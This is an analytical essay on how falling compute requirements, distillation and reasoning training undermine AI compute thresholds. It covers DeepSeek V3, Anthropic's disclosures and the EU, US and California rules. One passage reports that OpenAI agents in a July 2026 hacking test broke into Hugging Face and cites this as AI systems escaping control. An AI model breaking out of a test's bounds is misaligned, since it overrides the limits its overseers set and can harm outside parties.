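In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3 with a technical report that described the training in unusual detail. The company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for less than two months. (The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market after the first US export controls.) The run took 2.788 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

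2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The chip-hours are DeepSeek's own figure, but outsiders can compare them with its description of the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts design, so it uses only about 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 parameters × 1.48 × 10^13 tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

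To do that much work in the stated time, each chip had to average about a third of its peak speed, which is normal. The claim is therefore plausible, although nobody outside the company observed the run.

V3 used about a twelfth of the compute that Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B five months earlier, and a third of the EU threshold. Both models were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3, which accounts for nearly all of the difference in compute. That difference in parameters doesn't fully explain why V3 performed as well as Llama, since the experiments described earlier gave different results for how much compute a mixture-of-experts design saves.

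DeepSeek's technical report says that the $5.6 million covers only V3's official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the chips. Many commentators took it as the price of building a leading AI model, but DeepSeek never claimed that. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion on servers for all its work. Because DeepSeek published its method, someone copying V3 would need to pay for little more than the final run, while someone trying to invent the next such method would face costs closer to DeepSeek's own.

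Whether V3 broke the trend in algorithmic progress depends on which model it is compared with. V3 took about a twelfth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. That is equivalent to a fall of about 390-fold a year, far above any estimate of the trend. But Meta had chosen a simple design, and Llama was not especially efficient for its time. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3 and took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by outside estimate. If the compute needed fell threefold a year, matching GPT-4 would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP by the time of V3's release. If it fell sixfold a year, it would have taken about 9 × 10^23. V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 and was clearly better than the original GPT-4, so it was close to the trend or somewhat ahead of the slower rate.

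Dario Amodei reached a similar conclusion in a January 2025 essay. He assumed that costs fell about fourfold a year and that V3 was somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year. He wrote that, if so, a model costing about an eighth as much as those models would have been normal. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, but anyone can easily repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

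### Following a leader

DeepSeek's task in training V3 was easier because stronger models already existed. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, calls this drafting in a December 2026 analysis, comparing Chinese AI companies to a cyclist who can keep pace with much less effort by riding close behind the leader.

Distillation is the best-known way to use a stronger model to help train another. In the original method, a student model learns to match the probabilities that the stronger model, called the teacher, gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than ordinary text. Outsiders usually can't see them, so they train the student on the teacher's written answers instead.

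DeepSeek tested how much this helps when it released R1, the version of V3 that it had trained to reason. It started with a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Reasoning training alone, in which the model learned by trial and error, brought it to 47 per cent on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Training it instead on answers written by R1, a stronger model, brought it to about 73 per cent.

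Whether V3 itself depended on distillation is disputed. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek later wrote that it had not done so intentionally, but that the web pages it collected included many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from them indirectly.

ChinaTalk bases its estimate of the total benefit on work by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. The leading American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. By past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by only about seven months on average. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation offsets 6.5 of the 13 months.

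These figures can be converted into compute. If a 16-fold advantage equals 13 months, effective compute must be growing by

16^(12/13) ≈ 13-fold a year

which is close to fourfold growth in physical compute multiplied by threefold algorithmic progress. Distillation recovers half of the 13 months, so it is worth

16^(6.5/13) = 4 times as much compute

A Chinese company that distils could therefore use 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that would otherwise take 10^25. ChinaTalk acknowledges that the evidence for the estimate is scarce, and the result is sensitive to the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the 16-fold advantage amounts to only about ten and a half months, leaving a smaller gap for distillation to explain.

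Distillation is only part of the benefit. A follower can also adopt training methods that others have already shown to work at large scale, and so avoid paying for failures. It can save more by waiting, because American companies pay a premium for new datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring) that suppliers often sell more widely, and far more cheaply, a few months later. ChinaTalk therefore thinks drafting is worth more than 6.5 months in total. It also thinks the real American lead is about two months longer than release dates suggest, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models inside the company for months.

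American companies have tried to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the harvested data by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. OpenAI says that testers trying to recover hidden reasoning now succeed less than 1 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent.

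Coding is the hardest ability to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer can see every action, even if the reasoning stays hidden. The customer can also check whether the code works, so a follower can tell which examples are worth copying. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the Chinese company MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of 16 million exchanges with Claude by Chinese companies, and that it concentrated on coding. According to ChinaTalk, a later campaign by Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges and also targeted software engineering.

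A cap on the leaders would leave followers without stronger models to copy. ChinaTalk similarly argues that if American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap between them might change little. But under either a cap or a delay, developers could still distil the best existing open models, whose weights are available to anyone, up to the level those models have reached.

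Companies also distil their own models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) reports SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but never released it. Anthropic instead reportedly used it to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge Sonnet's answers. This would make commercial sense, because Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its earlier Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, and customers would prefer the smaller model if it could do most of the same work. In a case like this, the released model's own training compute understates the compute used to create it.

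### Reasoning training as a change of method

The most important recent change in how companies train language models is reasoning training. It starts with a model that has already learned to predict text. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps, and a program or another model checks each answer. Training then makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. The model gradually learns to plan, check its work and try again, which makes its answers much longer.

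Reasoning training at first produced large gains with little compute. In an essay written with staff of Google DeepMind, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, its first reasoning model. The score rose from 48 to 77 per cent on GPQA Diamond, and from 50 to 95 per cent on the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training used less than 10 per cent as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have changed the scores very little. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 from GPT-4o, so the figure is an informed guess. Part of the improvement comes from inference, since o1 uses far more compute to answer each question.

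Measurements of the underlying models support the comparison. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pre-training losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with his own company's losses. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that pre-training loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses any gain from reasoning training. He treats this as a weakness of basing limits on loss. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an account of his post on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the figures for OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

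| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

On the Epoch index, 6.5 points equal a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute. If Anthropic's version has the same scale, o1's lead over GPT-4o equals about an 11-fold rise in effective compute, and o3's about a 30-fold rise. On the same assumption, the gain for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI made mainly by scaling up pre-training, was less than fivefold. The estimate for o1 is close to the tenfold gain that Epoch AI found for early reasoning models by a different method.

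OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek had reproduced the method by January 2025, when it published R1 with its training recipe. DeepSeek had first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from about 10 per cent to 71 per cent over 8,000 training steps.

The compute behind that result is disputed. Epoch AI put it at a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek disclosed that R1-Zero had taken 101,000 H800 chip-hours and the whole of R1 147,000, which it valued at $294,000. A fifth of V3's compute is about 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP. To do that in 101,000 hours, each chip would have needed to run at

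6.6 × 10^23 FLOP / (101,000 × 3,600 s) ≈ 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s

which is almost twice its peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic that the earlier cluster calculations assume. If the chips worked about as efficiently as they did on V3, the share was closer to 4 per cent. Either DeepSeek's hours leave something out or Epoch AI's estimate is several times too high. In both cases, reasoning training added a great deal of ability for a small part of V3's budget.

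Epoch AI reports that compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that started with a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up in roughly four to seven months. In July 2025 xAI said that Grok 4's reinforcement learning had used about as much compute as its pre-training. Once the two are equal, compute for reasoning training can't grow much faster than the developer's total compute.

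Across released models, the effect was faster progress rather than a single jump. The Epoch index grew faster from spring 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that METR's time horizon grew 40 per cent faster from October of that year. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the change first came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's models show a similar doubling of pace only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same shift to large-scale reasoning training, a year later. This is an inference from sparse data, but it would mean that even a leading company can know about a method well before getting its full benefit.

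### What the next change of method might look like

Reasoning training is the closest known example of the breakthrough that critics of compute limits expect, but it was much smaller than the one Byrnes describes. A 10- to 30-fold gain would cut the compute needed for a capability from 10^26 FLOP to between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25. That would be enough to get under a threshold with a small safety margin, but bringing the capability within reach of a single chip would take a roughly 10,000-fold gain.

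The method also depended on starting with a strong model. Pachocki writes that GPT-4's ability to use written reasoning productively motivated OpenAI to develop the method. DeepSeek's experiment with the 32-billion-parameter model also suggests that reasoning training works less well on weaker models. So the method reduced the compute needed to add abilities to a large model, but not the compute needed to make the large model itself.

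That distinction matters less once companies release large models openly. Anyone could download V3 and give it reasoning training for a few hundred thousand dollars. A rule that counts all the compute behind a model would include V3's pre-training, but a rule that detects large new training runs would miss a run of 147,000 chip-hours, which 200 chips can finish in a month. If the next method also works on finished models, people could immediately use it to improve every model that is already public, and a limit on future pre-training won't prevent this.

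Regulators had some warning because the method appeared first at large companies, but only about four months passed between the preview and an openly available version. The next method could come from a company that keeps it secret or from a group that never releases its model, and one case can't show which is more likely.

Pachocki expects that AI systems could help find the next change. He says OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics quite suddenly, once pre-training loss had fallen to about 0.76, and he thinks a similar "avalanche" of improvements in pre-training is possible as soon as 2027. This would threaten compute limits more than another improvement in post-training, since pre-training determines the minimum compute needed for a strong model. But he acknowledges that deep learning research requires many experiments, unlike mathematics, which needs almost none.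 OpenAI's losses already fell faster in 2026, which the company attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

### Frontier models from smaller runs

Reasoning training also broke the pattern of using more compute for each new flagship model. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, published by Epoch AI in September 2025, relies on estimates because OpenAI had disclosed neither figure. Epoch AI argued that post-training had become the better use of additional compute, but that doing it at full scale on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and compute than OpenAI could spare while competitors were releasing new models, so OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again once OpenAI had larger clusters and had worked out how to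 scale up post-training.

A rule based on GPT-4.5's compute would therefore have missed GPT-5, the more capable model. Kaplan makes the same point about a limit on pre-training loss, which would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, an essay by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that OpenAI's pre-training losses barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of the company's progress in that time must then have come from post-training and reasoning. He cautions that the data may be unreliable because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens and measured the losses on a small amount of text. The losses have fallen sharply since GPT-5.3, so pre-training is improving again.

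Compute comparisons between companies are even less consistent. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. xAI trained it on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, nearly a hundred times as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3.

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, he said Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some had used considerably less. He concluded that compute is a less accurate guide to the frontier than people assume and that much recent progress came from better algorithms, though he said compute remains an important foundation of AI research. Anthropic has proposed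 lowering the threshold for regulation to 10^25 FLOP, which McCandlish expects would affect his company more than most.

If the statement is accurate, some of the strongest models of 2026 used less than a fifth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. That alone doesn't show a break in the trend, because at a sixfold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given performance, matching Grok 4 would have taken only about 8 × 10^25 FLOP by mid-2026. Grok 4 was also probably an inefficient model. A much stronger model trained with well under 10^26 FLOP would be ahead of the trend, but Anthropic hasn't said how much compute each model used.

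### What Anthropic's figure might leave out

McCandlish's statement gives an upper limit but no counting method, and the result could depend on several choices, including which stages of training are counted. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified on X that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning. That resolves the most obvious ambiguity, although the report is second-hand.

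Compute used for other models that contributed to training is a larger uncertainty. Epoch AI points out that a distilled model depends on compute used to train the teacher, generate examples with it and train the student, and that current policies typically count only the student's training. Producing synthetic text for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as its pre-training, an unusually high share. Developers also use compute to train reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning, and to generate the millions of answers involved. If Anthropic used a larger model to teach a smaller one, as SemiAnalysis says it did in 2024, the smaller model's total could be below 10^26 while the combined total for both models exceeded it.

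Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same LessWrong discussion, suspects that something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.8, which he thinks may have learned partly from a larger model, Claude Mythos 5. He also suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI continue pre-training an existing model and release the result as a new one. A company could then report either the compute used since the last release or the total since the beginning, which might be several times larger.

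FLOP counts also depend on the type of arithmetic. Chips can use 16-bit numbers or less precise 8-bit ones. On Nvidia's Rubin chips, 8-bit operations are 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit ones, according to Nesov. A simple tally counts either operation as one FLOP, so two runs that occupied the same chips for the same time could differ more than fourfold in their FLOP counts.

"Most" also allows exceptions, and Nesov reads the statement as consistent with Anthropic having used more than 10^26 FLOP for its largest models, Mythos and Claude Fable. His working estimate for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP. He guesses that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching Fable 5 with them would still take about 10^26 FLOP. He bases these guesses on prices, chip capacity and published losses, and he previously overestimated the compute used for the Opus models.

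| Model | Training compute | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | About 4 × 10^25 FLOP | Calculated from Meta's disclosures |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | Calculated from DeepSeek's disclosures |
| R1-Zero, reasoning training only (2025) | 4 to 20 per cent of V3's | Disputed between DeepSeek's chip-hours and Epoch AI's estimate |
| Grok 4 (2025) | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate |
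| GPT-5 (2025) | About 10^26 FLOP, and less than GPT-4.5 | Epoch AI's estimate |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Below 10^26 FLOP | Anthropic's statement, with no counting method |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | About 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Nesov's guess |

Outside evidence partly supports McCandlish's view that algorithms matter. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), an independent estimate, attributes perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of AI progress to better algorithms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data. As quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was "confident" that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. But the public version omits most of the evidence METR found most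 informative, which Anthropic removed, so readers can't check the claim.

Anthropic had reasons both to make the disclosure and to avoid it. It gains a reputation for efficiency, and McCandlish said he believes its training is more efficient than its competitors', although he can't see their data. It also gave competitors useful information and supported a threshold that would cover more of its own models. Those disadvantages make the statement more credible but don't make up for the missing definition.

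### Growing clusters and open models

Smaller training runs have not meant smaller companies or fewer chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and a gigawatt of them would need less than a week. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. If Anthropic now trains most of its models with less than 10^26 FLOP, each of those final training runs takes up only a small part of its capacity, leaving the rest for experiments, generating synthetic data, serving customers and running AI agents that do research.

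That other compute may be responsible for much of the progress in algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, examines METR's conclusion that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI doing research. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, which gives the company a strong reason to expand its experiments in proportion. When Tadepalli allows for this, the share due to AI falls below half. He concludes that regulators should consider limiting research compute, which a threshold on individual training runs doesn't limit. He assumes Anthropic would want to expand its experiments this way, and METR could not publish the data that might confirm it.

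Training runs may also start growing again. Epoch AI expected this for GPT-6, and Nesov expects Anthropic to begin a run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 15 times California's threshold, in January 2027. If he is right, the smaller runs of 2025 and 2026 were a pause while companies worked out how to use reasoning training. Either way, the companies with the most compute keep an advantage that the compute used for a single model doesn't reflect.

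Developers behind the frontier have trailed it by a fairly steady margin. Chinese companies, which lag by seven months on average, publish the weights of many of their strongest models, so their lag also roughly indicates how soon a frontier ability becomes available to everyone. The compute needed for a given ability falls six- to tenfold a year, or about three- to fourfold in seven months. An ability that first took 10^26 FLOP would then take about 3 × 10^25. That is still about 2,500 H100s running for a year, so a developer training from scratch needs a cluster that inspectors could find. People who download the resulting model don't need to train anything, so a limit on training compute affects them only if it stops the model from being made.

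## How laws and proposals have responded to falling compute needs

Lawmakers knew when they wrote the first compute thresholds that the numbers would go out of date. The 2023 US order, the EU's AI Act and California's law each included a way to revise the number, or at least review it. Yet California still uses the threshold of 10^26 operations that the White House chose in October 2023. If compute needs have fallen threefold a year since then, a capability that took 10^26 operations now takes about 3 × 10^24, or about 4 × 10^23 if they have fallen sixfold a year. In late 2026 politicians and companies were arguing over whether to lower the threshold, while several proposals relied on criteria other than compute.

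### Whether a fixed number can work

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed number to separate dangerous models from safe ones. For example, Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters released two years earlier, in 2022. Such gains came from cleaner data, training on instructions, distillation and tools that a model can use after training, and most of these add little to a FLOP count. Scaling laws don't help much because they predict loss, not which abilities will appear. When she wrote, no released model was known to have passed 10^26 FLOP, so the US government had set its threshold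 above every model it could study.

Heim and Koessler, writing in the same year, accepted much of this criticism but still defended compute thresholds, because compute would serve only as a first filter and capability tests would be used to determine what the developer must do next. A model wrongly caught by the filter would then need only one evaluation. Hooker's criticism is much weaker against this use of thresholds than against rules in which compute alone determines a developer's duties.

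Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds as a filter doesn't help with the models the filter misses, and on this point the evidence since 2024 favours Hooker. DeepSeek's V3 shows a filter failing, because it outperformed the original GPT-4 using a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, while GPT-4 had used about twice the threshold. BLOOM and Aya don't show this, since both were far below any threshold. A defender can answer that GPT-4's abilities were no longer the most worrying ones by the time V3 came out. That is true, but only because nobody has shown that a GPT-4-level model can cause a catastrophe. The defence also works only if somebody keeps updating the threshold and somebody tests the models it catches.

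### Who can change the number

The EU has the most complete procedure for updating its compute threshold. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, passing 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that the provider can contest. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, including in response to algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. An amendment takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, which they can extend to six. If compute needs fall sixfold a year, they drop by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 during that wait, which is tolerable.

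The Commission can designate models below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. Its criteria include benchmark results, how autonomously the model works and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This power covers surprisingly capable small models, but providers only have to notify the Commission of models that reach the threshold, so it would have to learn of smaller ones some other way.

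In the United States, President Biden's order told the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report and to update the definition regularly. Until the department wrote its definition, a threshold of 10^26 operations applied. The department proposed a rule in September 2024 that kept the same threshold, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 before any update.

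California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The California Legislature's text would have required a state agency to issue regulations updating this definition by January 2027 and every year afterwards. The dollar amounts would have changed only with inflation, according to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

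That cost test would have moved the compute threshold in the wrong direction, raising it while the compute needed for any given capability was falling. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million at 2024 rental prices, so a model would have needed roughly 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP to cost $100 million. With the price of computing halving every 2.1 years, that figure would have reached about 2.9 × 10^26 FLOP by late 2026.

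Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which has the same 10^26 compute threshold. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that the new law dropped the most criticised features of SB 1047, including rules that would have made cloud companies identify their customers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 places duties only on developers. California therefore depends on developers to count their own compute and gets no separate record from the companies that own the chips.

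The legislature also made SB 53 narrower and harder to change as it moved towards passage. In July 2025, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, members added a test of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening startups. According to the committee's September analysis, further amendments made in response to opponents raised the revenue test to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation.

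The final law counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. All developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report and report safety incidents. According to the National Law Review, only those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular risk assessments. Every year from January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department takes public comments on each definition, but changing any of them requires a new act.

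| Rule | What brings a model or developer within it | Who can change the number | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | A state agency, yearly | Vetoed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | The Commission, unless Parliament or governments object | In force |
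| SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, after a yearly recommendation | In force |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | 10^25 FLOP and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending | A government agency reviews the criteria at least yearly | Proposal |

In a finding reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the state's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Waiting to legislate is reasonable if compute needs decline gradually and foreseeably, but it is a poor plan if they drop suddenly. A California law passed in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. At a rate of six- to tenfold a year, compute needs would fall another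 7- to 12-fold between December 2026 and that date.

Resistance to adjustable thresholds has a reasonable basis, because if an agency can lower a threshold quickly, a hostile government could lower it until it covered anyone. The same objection came up over the FRONTIER Act, a 2026 federal bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the first analysis he came across conceded that the bill would not kill openly released models, but still judged it awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. The EU partly addresses this worry by letting elected bodies block changes that the executive proposes, which adds a few months to the process.

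### The argument over 10^25

Anthropic proposed a lower threshold in its June 2026 *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026). The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Covered companies would have to test for four kinds of risk (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research), publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. Anthropic acknowledges that the FLOP needed to train dangerous models may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

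For companies of that size, the lower threshold mainly changes which of their models the rules cover. McCandlish has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. If SB 53's method of counting gives the same result, the law did not require transparency reports for those models, even though Anthropic's larger models kept the company subject to the law. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would probably cover most of the smaller models.

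McCandlish has also claimed that California's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November, concluded that the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident out of scope. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the threshold did exclude that incident, it missed one of the clearest cases yet of AI systems escaping control.

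The lists of the report's recommendations do not show whether he is right. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap AI systems' work on their own successors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* gives a longer list. Neither list includes a new compute threshold.

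The incident may also have fallen outside SB 53 because the law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was reported hurt at Hugging Face. Lowering the threshold alone would not have fixed this. The November report would remove the death-or-injury condition, according to *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary by Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

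It is also unclear who the proposed standards would cover. The governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI developers", while Wiblin describes them as binding on every large frontier company. If the announcement were literally correct, the compute threshold would no longer determine who is covered, and very small developers could reasonably object.

On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP as too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said it was about a hundred times lower than the roughly 10^27 FLOP behind leading models, so it would cover developers of much weaker systems, and rich laboratories could afford compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

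Sacks's objection fails against the framework Anthropic published in June, because a company with less than $500 million in AI revenue and less than $1 billion in research spending would have no obligations under it, however large its model. The objection would be strong against a rule that used only the FLOP threshold, because the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million, which many startups could afford. His comparison with the frontier is also uncertain. If McCandlish is right about Anthropic's models, some of the strongest models of 2026 used less than ten times the compute of a 10^25 FLOP run.

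Congress has been moving away from compute as the main test. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act reserved full licensing for companies with very large revenue and AI spending, according to Mowshowitz. Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might advance it without Obernolte. According to a Politico report summarised by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, her new version would override only state laws weaker than itself, expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues mention no change to the coverage test, so it is unclear whether the bill would still depend on company size.

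### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

The table compares the main ways of dealing with falling compute needs. "Slow decline" means that compute needs fall steadily, by roughly three- to tenfold a year, and "sudden break" means that a new method cuts them a hundredfold or more in one step.

| Remedy | Does it survive a slow decline? | Does it survive a sudden break? | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
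| Lower the fixed number | For some years, if someone lowers it often enough | No | Each cut covers many more developers |
| Relative threshold | For frontier models only | No | It ignores older capabilities as they spread |
| Rules by company size | Yes, for large companies | Only if a large company finds the method | Small groups are exempt |
| Capability trigger | Yes | In law, but only if someone tests the model | Tests rarely prove that an ability is absent |
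| Limits on AI-run research | It may slow the decline | It may delay a discovery | Companies can relabel the work |
| Preparing for attacks | Yes, for some dangers | Partly | It takes years and doesn't cover loss of control |
| International cap and research ban | Longer than a cap alone | Only if the ban prevents the discovery | It restricts science and is hard to verify |

If a government keeps lowering a fixed compute threshold, the threshold will eventually cover developers the government does not want to regulate. The computing for a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, which some university groups can afford. A legislature could also write a law that lowers the threshold by a set factor each year. But it would have to choose the factor, and estimates of how much compute needs fall each year range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold. If the law assumed threefold and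 needs fell sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

Hooker suggested that governments wanting a compute threshold should make it relative, for example by covering the models that used the most compute among those released in the past year. Such a threshold would have moved down automatically when companies made smaller flagship models in 2025. It would also move up whenever the largest runs grew, so a capability covered one year would not be covered the next, just as more developers became able to reproduce it. To rank models, regulators would need compute reports from developers below the threshold. A model trained with a method that needed far less compute would rank near the bottom.

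Rules can apply to companies based on their size instead of the FLOP used to train each model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and suggested triggers such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. Large developers do most of the risky work on many models at once, including models they never release. Their spending stays high when individual training runs shrink, so they can't escape the rules by training better models with fewer operations.

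Whether the size test replaces the compute test or adds to it makes a large difference to which companies a rule covers. DeepSeek's spending on servers, as estimated by SemiAnalysis, may have been large enough to meet a spending test, but training V3 took less than 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic's framework requires a company to meet both tests, so it would not have covered DeepSeek on the basis of V3. A rule that required only one of them would have covered DeepSeek if it met the spending test, but would also have exposed small companies to the burden that worries Sacks.

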